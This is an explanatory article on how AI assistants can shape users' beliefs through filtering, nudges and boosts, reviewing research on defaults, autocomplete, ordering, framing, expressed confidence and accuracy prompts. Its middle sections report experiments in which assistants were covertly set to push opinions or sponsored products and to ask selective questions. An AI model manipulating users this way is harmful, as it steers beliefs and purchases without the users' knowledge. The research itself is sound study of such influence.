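# Epistemic nudges and boosts by AI assistants as alternatives to filtering

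## What are epistemic nudges and boosts, and how do they differ from filtering?

AI assistants answer factual questions for people who often cannot check the answers themselves. Designers can try to help these users form truer beliefs in three ways. With filtering, the assistant withholds information that would mislead users. With an epistemic nudge ("epistemic" means concerned with knowledge and belief), the assistant keeps that information but arranges it so that users lean towards the truth. With an epistemic boost, the assistant teaches users something that helps them judge the next claim as well as the current one.

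The terms "nudge" and "boost" come from public policy. Nudges became famous through *Nudge*, a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and most early examples concerned behaviour, such as pension saving, canteen food and organ donation. Boosts came later, from the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, who thought behavioural science could offer governments more than ways to steer people. Philosophers have separately discussed filtering information for a person's own good, which they call epistemic paternalism.

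An invented example shows how the methods differ. A user pastes in an article saying that a dietary supplement "halves the risk of stroke" and asks whether it is true. The article is on the website of a company that sells the supplement, and the claim rests on one trial, in which strokes fell from 2 in every 1,000 people to 1 in every 1,000. Medical bodies have looked at the supplement and do not recommend it for preventing strokes.

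### Filtering and epistemic paternalism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman framed the debate in a 1991 paper on the control of communication in law and society. Under American rules of evidence, judges sometimes keep relevant facts from a jury, such as facts about the defendant's character, because jurors would give them too much weight. This breaks a norm, quoted in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (Joshi, 2025), that whoever controls the evidence on a question ought to share all of it that they easily can. Goldman held that withholding evidence can be right when it leaves people more likely to believe the truth.

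An assistant that filters follows the judge's example when it answers the supplement question. It says that doctors do not recommend the supplement against strokes and leaves out the trial, reasoning that most readers make too much of one favourable result. The reply contains nothing false, but the user never learns that the trial produced a figure worth asking about.

Filtering of this kind can lead people to true beliefs without making them more careful readers. In *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?*, Fratantonio imagines Jenny, who believes whatever she reads in a book, whether history or fantasy. Her parents take away every fantasy book. Jenny then reads in a history book that the Second World War ended in 1945 and believes it. Her belief is true and rests on good evidence, and she could not easily have gone wrong, so it plausibly counts as knowledge.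 But she is no more careful a reader than before, and if her parents return one fantasy book, she may soon believe in unicorns. Similarly, the supplement user is right about this article but just as likely to be misled by the next one.

Goldman's definition covers only withholding. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, in a 2013 book defending epistemic paternalism, widened it to mean interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them about the interference, in order to improve their beliefs. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, gives good reasons for the wider definition. A teacher can present two theories, dwell on the simplicity of one and say nothing about how much the other explains. A doctor can tell a patient about her condition when she has asked not to know. Someone can choose the order in which to present evidence, which often affects what people conclude even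 though it would make no difference to an ideal reasoner. None of these people withholds evidence about the question itself, yet all of them may be acting paternalistically. On the narrow definition, an assistant that only reorders its answer could not be paternalistic, which settles the question too easily.

Jackson also finds the wider definition inadequate. She would replace lack of consultation with lack of consent, because someone might consult you, hear you refuse and interfere anyway. She adds that the interference must be intentional and significant, since a talkative neighbour who tells you unrequested facts is hardly a paternalist, but she admits that "significant" and "consent" are both vague. A user who asks an AI assistant a question consents to an answer, for example, but it is much less clear whether she also consents to an omission or to a particular order of presentation.

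Jackson concludes that interference for purely epistemic reasons is rare. Judges, for example, keep evidence from juries largely because they want to convict the guilty and free the innocent. In the supplement case, the assistant's designers presumably care about the user's health and money as well as her beliefs. The term here covers interference that aims at better beliefs among other things, because requiring purely epistemic motives would leave few cases to discuss.

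Critics of epistemic paternalism have pressed five objections.

1. It interferes with inquiry. People are entitled to look into a question in their own way, and the paternalist meddles without asking them.
2. It bypasses reason. The paternalist changes what people believe by some route other than giving them reasons they can weigh.
3. The paternalist may be wrong. An intervention that pushes people towards what its designer takes for the truth will push them into error whenever the designer is mistaken.
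4. It treats people as incompetent. The practice presupposes that adults cannot handle evidence that someone else can.
5. It imposes a view of what is worth knowing. Somebody has to decide which truths matter, and whether true belief is the only thing that matters.

The third objection is stronger than it looks, because someone who intervenes may need to be right about more than the question at hand. Joshi argues that pieces of evidence interact across everything a person knows, so an intervention on one topic can distort her reasoning on another. A user who never hears about weak trials with favorable results might come to think that published trials are seldom misleading. Joshi concludes that a paternalist would need an exceptionally strong epistemic position to be justified, which few people have in practice.

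The paternalist's own words support the fourth objection. In *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, Pritchard (2013) quotes Goldman's remark that the rules of evidence protect jurors from their "folly", much as parents keep dangerous toys from children.

Pritchard's concern bears on the fifth. Goldman judges epistemic paternalism by veritism, the view that true belief is the only fundamental epistemic good. On this view, how a person came by a true belief adds nothing to its epistemic value, just as two identical cups of coffee are equally good whichever machine made them. A user who doubts the supplement because the assistant hid the trial then does as well, on this occasion, as one who worked out what was wrong with the claim. Pritchard can reply that even if veritism is correct about *epistemic* value, knowledge may be worth more than mere true belief in other ways, such as practically,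 which would give a paternalist some reason to prefer methods that produce knowledge.

### Nudges

Choice architecture is the setting in which people choose, including the order of the options, the default and the wording. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of that setting that "alters people's behavior in a predictable way" without forbidding any option or changing economic incentives much. A nudge must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Their example is putting fruit at eye level in a canteen, whereas banning junk food would not count as a nudge.

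The best-known example of a nudge comes from pension schemes. *Nudging and Boosting Financial Decisions* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2019) describes a programme called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree today to put part of their future pay rises into a retirement account. Because people give too much weight to present rewards, the programme asks for a future sacrifice. Because they dislike losses, it ties contributions to pay rises, so take-home pay may never visibly fall. Few employees leave, since people seldom get round to changing anything. Participants save more, but the programme relies on their impatience and inertia and leaves both unchanged.

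Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, calls nudges libertarian because they leave people free to choose, and paternalistic because they may make up for missing information or a bias. He wants nudges to leave people better off "as judged by themselves". This criterion suits pensions better than beliefs. An employee can tell whether she is glad of her savings, but a user with a false belief about a supplement does not feel worse off. Epistemic nudges, which target what people believe, therefore depend more than other nudges on their designer being right, so objection 3 is stronger against them.

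The nudging reply to the supplement question withholds nothing. The assistant starts with the medical consensus, then explains the limits of a single trial, and mentions the article's claim last, in a subordinate clause. The user can read to the end, reopen the article and make up her own mind. But the designer can reasonably expect more users to doubt the claim than if it had come first.

Barton and Grüne-Yanoff distinguish three kinds of nudge by mechanism. A heuristic-triggering nudge, such as a default or a frame, sets off a mental shortcut and uses it. The consensus-first reply is of this kind if it works because people give more weight to whatever comes first. A heuristic-blocking nudge stops a shortcut from doing damage. The standard example is a compulsory cooling-off period before a purchase, and an assistant could do something similar by asking the user how sure she is before it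 gives any verdict. An informing nudge just supplies a relevant fact. A sign saying that a river is dangerous to swim in changes behaviour predictably because most people want to avoid drowning, and a note that the website sells the supplement may change beliefs in the same way.

The same intervention can fall into more than one category. A shocking health warning on a cigarette packet informs smokers and also exploits how easily vivid images come to mind. Whether nudging bypasses reason therefore depends on the kind of nudge. Objection 2 applies most directly to triggering nudges and hardly applies to a plain statement of fact.

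Thaler and Sunstein argue for nudging partly on the grounds that choice architecture is inevitable, since a canteen has to arrange its food somehow. The argument extends easily to assistants, because a written reply has to present information in some order. This does not justify choosing an order for its effect on belief, but it does mean that an assistant cannot avoid deciding how to arrange its answers.

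### Boosts

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff define boosts as interventions that target people's competences rather than their immediate behaviour. A boost may train the mind, redesign the environment (for example, by putting statistics into a clearer format), or both. People then use the competence for their own ends. Someone who understands medical statistics better may take a screening test or refuse it, and the boost has worked either way. A boost needs the person's active cooperation, so its purpose has to be visible to her, and she can decline it.

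In the boosting reply, the assistant gives the user two questions to ask and shows her how to answer them. The first is who runs the site. To find out, she leaves the article, searches for what others say about its publisher, and discovers a company with something to sell. Professional fact-checkers use this method, called lateral reading, and *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025) lists training in it among its examples of boosts.

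The second question is "half of what?" A fall from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 is a relative reduction of 50% but an absolute reduction of only 0.1 percentage points. If the trial is right, 1,000 people have to take the supplement for one of them to avoid a stroke over the period it covered. The article's phrase "halve the risk" would also describe a fall from 200 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000, which would spare 100 people in 1,000 a stroke. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff give relative risks as an example of health information that misleads people.

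How long the help lasts depends on what the assistant does with these figures. A short-term boost improves performance only in the present context. In work from the 1990s that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe, students, patients, doctors and lawyers all reasoned better about probability problems when researchers restated them as natural frequencies, or plain counts of cases. The researchers taught them nothing and did not aim to improve their reasoning beyond those problems. A long-term boost leaves a lasting skill. In a 2001 study, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer used a computer tutorial to teach people to turn probabilities into frequencies themselves, and found no drop in performance after 15 weeks. An assistant gives a short-term boost when it converts "half" into "2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000", and a long-term one if the user learns to look for the missing baseline whenever she sees a percentage.

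A boost of this sort can be brief. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff estimate that many boosts take between a few minutes and a few hours, and they suggest that people are most willing to learn a skill when they have just run into a need for it. A user who has pasted in an article and asked about it is at such a moment. If she only wants the answer, she can ignore the lesson.

### Telling nudges from boosts

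Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff set out seven differences between nudges and boosts in *Nudging and Boosting* (2017) and again in 2019. They compare nudges that don't try to educate with boosts meant to last, which are the clearest examples of each type.

| Dimension | Non-educative nudge | Long-term boost |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Behaviour | Competences |
| Research behind it | Studies that show people making systematic errors | Studies that accept the mind's limits and look for abilities to build on |
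| Causal route | Harnesses biases and inertia through the choice architecture | Changes skills, knowledge, decision tools or the environment |
| Model of the mind | A fast automatic system and a slow deliberate one | Various models, all of which treat mental processes as malleable |
| Reversibility | Behaviour goes back once the intervention ends | Effects of a successful boost persist |
| Ambition | Repairs serious mistakes in a particular setting | Equips people for a whole domain, or for several |
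| Ethical implications | May violate autonomy and transparency | Has to be transparent, and people may decline it |

The list comes from the two people who proposed boosts, one of whom had worked in the research programme that rejects the more pessimistic view of human reasoning. They say they do not mean to champion either method. But the last row leans towards boosts, and the claim that boosts are morally safer needs its own argument.

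Reversibility is the dimension an experimenter can use to tell a nudge from a boost. If an effective intervention is removed, everything else stays the same, and behaviour returns to what it was, the intervention was probably a nudge. If the change persists, it was more likely a boost, because nudges leave competences unchanged, while a competence, once acquired, should remain. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff allow one exception. A repeated nudge may leave people with a routine that continues after the nudge is removed. They say that such a nudge has a boosting side effect and has in that sense become a boost.

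Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff wrote the test for behaviour, and it is harder to apply to beliefs. The user who read the consensus first may well still doubt the supplement a month later, but she has learned no skill, and it would be odd to call the reply a boost just because her doubt has lasted. The test gives a more sensible result if the experimenter looks at how she handles a *new* claim without help. Suppose she reads elsewhere that a tea "cuts the risk of dementia by 40%". If she asks "40% of what?", she has carried something over from the earlier reply. If she accepts the claim as readily as she first accepted the stroke claim, the reply changed only her belief about the supplement.

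Some interventions are both nudges and boosts. Sunstein uses the term educative nudges for warnings, reminders and disclosures that help people deliberate, and has written that "some of the best nudges are boosts". Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff concede that educative nudges and short-term boosts largely overlap, since both fix a local problem and require a little motivation and skill from the person they help. For example, the assistant's addition of "2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000" beside the word "half" could be called either a nudge or a boost.

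Herzog and Hertwig do not concede that boosting as a whole is a branch of nudging. No government controls how every drug company or clinic presents its statistics, so people need skills that work where there is no helpful label. They therefore describe educative nudges as a minimal version of informing and educating citizens. The same reasoning applies to an AI assistant. Its users also read news sites, talk to relatives and see advertisements, and the careful ordering of its own replies doesn't help them there.

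### Measuring the result

To know whether any of these methods works, researchers need to measure more than how many falsehoods people believe. They usually measure discernment, which is the share of true claims a person accepts minus the share of false claims she accepts. Suppose a user accepts 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so her discernment is 30 percentage points. After a month of warnings from her assistant, she accepts 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones. A study that showed her only false claims would report a success, because her belief in them fell by 10 points. But her discernment is still 30 points. She has become more suspicious of all claims without getting better at telling true from false. If she had still accepted 70% of true claims, her discernment would have risen to 40 points.

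Whether general suspicion helps or harms her depends on how much of what she reads is true. If 90 of 100 claims are true, she judges 69 correctly before the warnings (accepting 63 true claims and rejecting 6 false ones) and 61 afterwards. If 90 of the 100 are false, she judges 61 correctly before the warnings and 69 afterwards.

Filtering changes this mix of claims and need not change her acceptance rates. If she sees 50 true claims and 50 false ones, at her original rates she ends up with 20 false beliefs. If a filter removes half the false claims first, she ends up with 10, but her discernment stays at 30 points.

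## How can an assistant steer a user towards a particular belief?

The consensus-first reply to the supplement question is a heuristic-triggering nudge that works through the order of information. An assistant can steer users similarly through defaults, emphasis, wording and how sure it sounds.

Most of the relevant experiments steered people towards a product, a candidate or a political opinion, and few checked whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. They are still informative about epistemic nudges, because readers tend to favour the first answer whether or not it is true.

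### Defaults

A default is what happens if the user does nothing. People tend to stay with it because changing it takes effort, which is also why few employees leave Save More Tomorrow. An assistant's defaults include whether sources appear under every answer or only after a click, and whether a reply is a two-line verdict or a full discussion of the evidence. If the interface hides sources by default, many people who ask about the supplement will probably never see where the answer came from, although one click would show them.

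The closest evidence comes from drafting tools. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions. They then gave each writer an AI-written paragraph expressing the same opinion and asked them to edit it until it reflected what they thought. The writers changed it only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were minor.

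Inertia may not be the main reason people keep the AI's text. In 63% of cases, the writers said they preferred the AI's paragraph to the one they had already written themselves. The editing rate doesn't distinguish people who keep a text because they like it from those who keep it because it is there. A cleaner experiment would assign the default at random, for example by showing sources automatically to half of an assistant's users and only on request to the rest, and then compare what the two groups believe.

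### Suggestions while the user writes

Each phrase that autocomplete suggests acts as a default, because pressing a key takes less effort than composing a sentence. In the best-known experiment on its effects, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without suggestions. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

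Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

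Convenience explains only part of this effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. People who spent four to six minutes on the task still leaned towards the assistant's view, though the effect on their writing was about half as large as among those who finished in under 160 seconds. Few participants noticed the slant, and even among those whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

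Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on that study, has since led similar experiments on more divisive questions, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. The work, published in March 2026, involved more than 2,500 people, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who did not. The shift appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did little to reduce it.

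In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how suggestions can influence people who reject them. They interviewed 19 people while showing them replays of their own writing sessions, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out what they thought, so the writers began to assess the suggested idea instead of looking for their own. Topics the assistant raised tended to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Yet the writers felt fully in control, because they could always edit the result.

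This casts some doubt on the idea that a nudge is easy to avoid. Users don't have to accept a suggestion, but reading it seems to be enough to influence them, and by then it is too late to avoid it. The experiments also measure more than the effect of a default, because suggestions can contain arguments. One suggestion in the 2026 study was that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A biased writing assistant supplies one-sided arguments while people are forming a view, and those arguments may account for much of the effect.

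### Order and salience

People tend to remember best what they read first (the primacy effect), and they adjust too little from the first figure or verdict they see (anchoring). Search engines may also have taught people to trust the top result. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 paper, proposes that people learn this trust because most searches are for simple facts and the right answer comes first, and that they then carry it over to questions with no settled answer.

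The largest order effects come from this group's experiments. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes one in which 208 people researched two candidates on a search engine that ranked results in favour of one. The share who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 44.1%. Participants' impression of that candidate hardly changed, but their average rating of the rival fell from 7.07 to 4.42. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) extended the method to questions such as whether fracking is harmful, with participants who initially had no strong opinion. The group says that biased results shift opinions there too.

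Rearranging a page that people can take in at a glance does little to change their views. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that stressed either benefits or harms. Summaries at the top shifted attitudes slightly more than those in the middle, but the difference was statistically reliable only for summaries that stressed harms. Position made no detectable difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

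The effect of order inside a chat also looks modest. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an ebook catalogue as sponsored, then had participants choose a book, some with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot placed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants picked one, compared with about 20% expected by chance. On a conventional search page that also moved sponsored books up, 22.4% did, which is not significantly different from the chatbot result. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, 61.2% did.

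Participants who saw neutral descriptions almost never worked out which books the chatbot had favoured. Some minded when Salvi and colleagues told them, and the share who wanted to keep their book rather than take a dollar fell by 3.2 percentage points.

The search and chat experiments measure different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But the gap between them probably has a lot to do with what people read. Participants in the candidate experiment opened about four results each, so the ranking largely determined which pages they saw, which is close to filtering. By contrast, someone who reads a five-sentence reply sees all five sentences, whatever order they are in.

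Whether a reply shows information immediately or leaves it behind a click may therefore matter more than the order of its sentences. This affects the information's salience, or how readily it catches the reader's attention. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, participants opened an average of 3.35 results when the search page included a box with a ready answer, compared with 4.25 without it. The box did not significantly increase the shift in votes. Moving the limits of the supplement trial into a collapsed "read more" section would not withhold them, but many users would leave without seeing them.

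Suggested follow-up questions also direct attention. Below the supplement answer, an interface might offer "What dose do people take?" or "Who paid for the trial?", which lead to very different conversations. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a related case, in which a shopping assistant asks the user questions. A platform that profits from one product could have the assistant ask only about the attribute where that product is strongest. Even if the user answers truthfully and the recommendation follows from her answer, she may get a worse product because the assistant never asked about what she valued most. The paper tested this in a simulation without human participants, so the results do not show how often real shoppers would be misled.

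### Framing

A frame is one of several ways of describing the same facts. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people liked a plan for fighting a disease better when it was described in terms of lives saved than in terms of deaths, although the expected outcomes were the same. The usual explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses, and the wording determines which they see.

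In experiments published in 2020, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier tested frames that an assistant could easily use. They told some participants that 999 out of 1,000 people have no severe side effects from vaccines, and others that 1 in 1,000 does. In another comparison, they said either that 90% of medical scientists think vaccines are safe or that 10% don't. The positive versions led to more favourable attitudes towards vaccination. But the participants already supported vaccination, so the result doesn't show that positive framing would persuade sceptics, the people such a nudge is meant for.

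Some frames change only the wording. A summary also frames its subject by what it stresses and leaves out, which is harder to tell apart from filtering. Xu and colleagues wrote summaries of this kind into their search pages. Compared with a page without one, a summary that stressed benefits moved attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation in favour of the topic, and one that stressed harms moved them about as far against it. Both effects were larger than the effect of position. The summaries that stressed benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI.

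Language models also introduce frames that nobody chose. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane et al., 2025) compared AI summaries with their sources and found that the summary changed the sentiment in 26.42% of cases and gave extra weight to earlier parts of the text in 10.12%. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, reports that older models often made the text blander, and that the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) analysed news summaries from 27 models and found that they often had higher rates of framing than summaries written by people, with elevated rates on science and public health.

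Framing can affect decisions even when it is unintended. Alessa and colleagues gave 70 people either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, participants said they would buy the product in 52% of cases after reading the original and 84% after reading the summary. However, MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* reports that the researchers had looked for examples of extreme reframing, such as a clearly negative review that became positive, so a typical summary would presumably have a much smaller effect.

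### Expressed confidence

An assistant can steer a user's beliefs by how confident it sounds, because people often take confidence as a sign of knowledge. They may have learned how far to trust a friend's or a doctor's confidence, but a fluent assistant can sound equally sure whether it is right or wrong. Small choices of wording affect how sure it sounds, such as whether a reply about a supplement begins "This does not prevent strokes" or "I'm not certain, but the evidence looks weak".

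In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

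Long explanations can give a similar impression of authority. Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

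Assistants can also remove signs of doubt from other people's writing. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, readers rated writers 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale when AI had helped with the text. The increase was 18.3 points for writers at the 10th percentile of perceived confidence and 2.6 points for those at the 90th. If an assistant helps someone write a tentative claim, the text may therefore lose the hesitation that would have made readers careful.

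Whether an assistant's expressed confidence counts as a triggering nudge depends on what determines it. Confidence that matches how often the assistant is right about such questions gives the user useful information. If designers make the assistant sound surer about vaccines than its evidence warrants, because confident answers convince more people, they are exploiting confidence as a cue. The user can't tell from a single reply whether the confidence is warranted or exaggerated.

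### How large are the effects of nudges?

Researchers usually report the size of a nudge's effect as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the average outcomes with and without the nudge, divided by the standard deviation. With a *d* of 0.2, the average person in the nudged group scores higher than about 58% of people in the other group. The survey after the 2023 writing experiment showed shifts of about this size.

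The best-known estimate of how well nudges work in general comes from *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022). Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.43. Changing the structure of a choice, such as by setting a new default, worked better than changing how the options were described. But they also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

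Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data later that year, in *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*. They used statistical models that adjusted for that bias, and the estimated average effect fell to 0.04, with zero still plausible. With an effect of that size, the average nudged person scores higher than only about 52% of people who weren't nudged.

Some nudges may still work. Szaszi and colleagues replied, also in 2022, that the studies differ too much to expect one consistent effect. An average over pension defaults and reminder letters is a poor guide to either. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided publication bias more directly by using the full records of two American organisations that run nudge trials for governments. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points across 126 trials, against 8.7 in a comparable set of trials from academic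 journals.

These figures mostly concern behaviour, so they are only a rough guide to beliefs. They suggest that rewording or reordering a reply will usually change beliefs only slightly, and that a dramatic result from one small study deserves suspicion. The AI experiments fit this reasonably well. Shifts were large when an assistant argued for something or when a ranking controlled what people read, and small when the same material was only reordered. But if ten million people ask an assistant about a topic, even a shift of two percentage points changes what 200,000 of them believe.

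### Why every reply has some influence

Every reply has to put its points in some order, choose words for any risk it describes, and leave out most of what is known about the subject. Bhat and colleagues point out that any writing assistant must choose which framings, examples or arguments to present, even if its makers try to keep overt politics out of it. An assistant can also influence people without its makers intending it. The summarising models changed the tone of their sources without being told to, and Jakesch and colleagues warn that a language model "may be opinionated by accident". Designers who ignore presentation will get whatever presentation the model's training happened to produce.

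Steering here means choosing a presentation *because* of the belief it will produce. Designers can choose on other grounds, so they don't have to steer, though some people argue that they can only choose which way. For example, they can have the assistant answer the user's question before adding background, because the user asked for the answer. They can describe a risk both ways, saying that 1 person in 1,000 has severe side effects and 999 don't. Alessa and colleagues tested a summarization method that divides the source into three parts and gives each about a third of the summary, so that the opening doesn't crowd out the rest.

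When there is no good reason to present answers in a particular order, the assistant can pick one at random. Suppose the first of two answers gains four percentage points in belief because of its position. A fixed order always gives that advantage to the same answer, while a random order gives it to each answer half the time, so the effects cancel out across all users. The order still influences individual users, but nobody has chosen it to favor a particular answer.

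Designers who know about order effects can foresee how an order will influence users without choosing it for that influence, though a critic might argue that foresight alone means they are no longer innocent. One way to tell whether they chose a rule for its effect is to ask whether they would keep it if it favoured the opposite belief. "Answer the question first" passes this test because it would put good news about a supplement first as readily as bad news. A rule that describes vaccine risks by the number of people unharmed, but supplement risks by the number harmed, fails it.

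A rule of leading with the best-supported answer is harder to classify. It treats all topics alike, but it pushes users towards whatever the assistant takes to be true, as any attempt to answer a question does to some extent. The consensus-first reply could come from such a rule, and whether it counts as steering depends on why the designers chose that order. If they chose it because trials showed that it made more users doubt the supplement, they were steering, justifiably or not. The effect on belief is a by-product if they chose it because readers want the main answer early, even though the reply may be worded identically.

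## Do friction and reminders make users judge more accurately?

An assistant can also try to improve a user's judgement without pushing her towards any particular answer. Suppose the woman who asked about the supplement now wants help writing a post that recommends it to her friends. Before drafting it, the assistant could ask whether she thinks the claim is accurate, make her wait, or ask why she believes it. These are heuristic-blocking nudges, which add friction (a little extra time or effort) when people tend to judge hastily.

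Friction is less vulnerable than the steering methods to Objection 3, that the paternalist may be wrong. A reply that puts the consensus first misleads people if the consensus is wrong, but an assistant can ask "Do you think this is accurate?" without knowing the answer. However, friction relies on users' own ability to tell true from false, so it can't help much when they have no way of telling.

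### Accuracy prompts

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, argue that people often share false news that they would recognise as false if they thought about it. Social media draws their attention to other things, such as how funny a post is or how many friends liked it. Their model gives the appeal of sharing a post as:

U = −a₁β₁F + a₂β₂C₂ + … + aₖβₖCₖ

F is how false or misleading the post is, and β₁ is how much the person dislikes sharing falsehoods. Each C is some other feature, such as humour or political slant, and its β is how much she cares about it. Each *a* is 1 if she attends to that feature and 0 otherwise. She can attend to only a few features at once. The higher U is, the more likely she is to share the post.

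For example, a user who cares more about truth (β₁ = 5) than about humour (β₂ = 3) might see a post that is false (F = 1) and funny (C₂ = 1). If she considers both the falsehood and the joke, U is −2 and she probably won't share it. If she notices only the joke, U is 3 and she probably will. An accuracy prompt makes her more likely to consider whether the post is true (a₁ = 1), without changing what she cares about or teaching her anything.

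In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein, Mosleh and colleagues (2021) tested an accuracy reminder in three survey experiments with more than 1,100 people each. Some participants began by rating the accuracy of one non-political headline. Everyone then said how likely they would be to share true and false political headlines, and those who had first rated a headline were less willing to share the false ones.

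The researchers also ran an experiment on Twitter with people who had shared articles from Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that publish misleading stories. They sent each person a private message asking about the accuracy of a neutral headline, and randomised the date it arrived. Few people replied, but over the next 24 hours users shared news from more trustworthy sources. The experiment was too small to detect any longer-lasting effect.

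Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 experiments that their group had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Prompts increased sharing discernment, the gap between participants' willingness to share true and false headlines, by 72%, but this was a rise from only about 5 points to about 9 on a 100-point scale. The effect lasted through sessions of 20 to 30 headlines. The prompts had no detectable effect on the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks.

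In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) independently repeated one of the group's experiments on COVID-19 headlines. With 701 participants they found no effect. They then recruited 882 more, as their plan required, and found an effect about half the size of the original. They didn't adjust for having tested the data twice, so the result is somewhat more likely to be due to chance. They also found weak evidence that the prompt worked mainly on the first few headlines. Pennycook and Rand themselves see little reason to expect one prompt to work for long, because attention shifts easily.

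These experiments measured what people were willing to share, and the attention account doesn't require their beliefs to change. An accuracy prompt therefore mainly nudges behaviour, though it may improve the beliefs of people who would otherwise have seen the post. It does little for someone who asks an assistant whether an article is true, because she is already thinking about accuracy. It makes more sense when she asks for help sharing the article.

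Even then, a prompt may fail with the supplement article. In Pennycook and Rand's pooled data, prompts reduced sharing most for headlines that other people had rated as implausible. The article's claim that a supplement halves the risk of stroke isn't obviously absurd, and it comes from a real trial. A user who stops to consider it may decide it is accurate and post it.

### Asking for a reason

Asking for a reason requires more effort from users, because they have to look for evidence to support their judgement. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lisa Fazio in which people who paused to consider why a headline was true or false became less willing to share false news.

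Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tried a similar method with a language model. Students on a data science course wrote short research proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions to each. The researchers had designed four to be sound and four to be flawed. One flawed suggestion recommended a theory and supported it with invented references. In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and a random half also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

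The students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among those who didn't have to. They accepted slightly more of the sound ones, 86% against 81%, though that difference was not significant. Giving reasons therefore reduced over-reliance, or accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, without making students reject more good advice.

The students' reasons were often poor. One student accepted the invented theory because "extra evidence always nice", and some rejected all the flawed suggestions with "Not really necessary". Requiring reasons may have worked partly by slowing students down, or by making acceptance as much trouble as rejection. Tao and colleagues say their design can't identify the mechanism. The study also covered only one exercise, and students who had to give reasons every week might soon type "looks good" without reading.

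### Answering before the AI does

Designers of decision aids have borrowed a stronger kind of friction from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors before they settle on a diagnosis. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. One version requires the user to commit to an answer before she sees the AI's. This should reduce anchoring because she already has her own answer to compare with the AI's.

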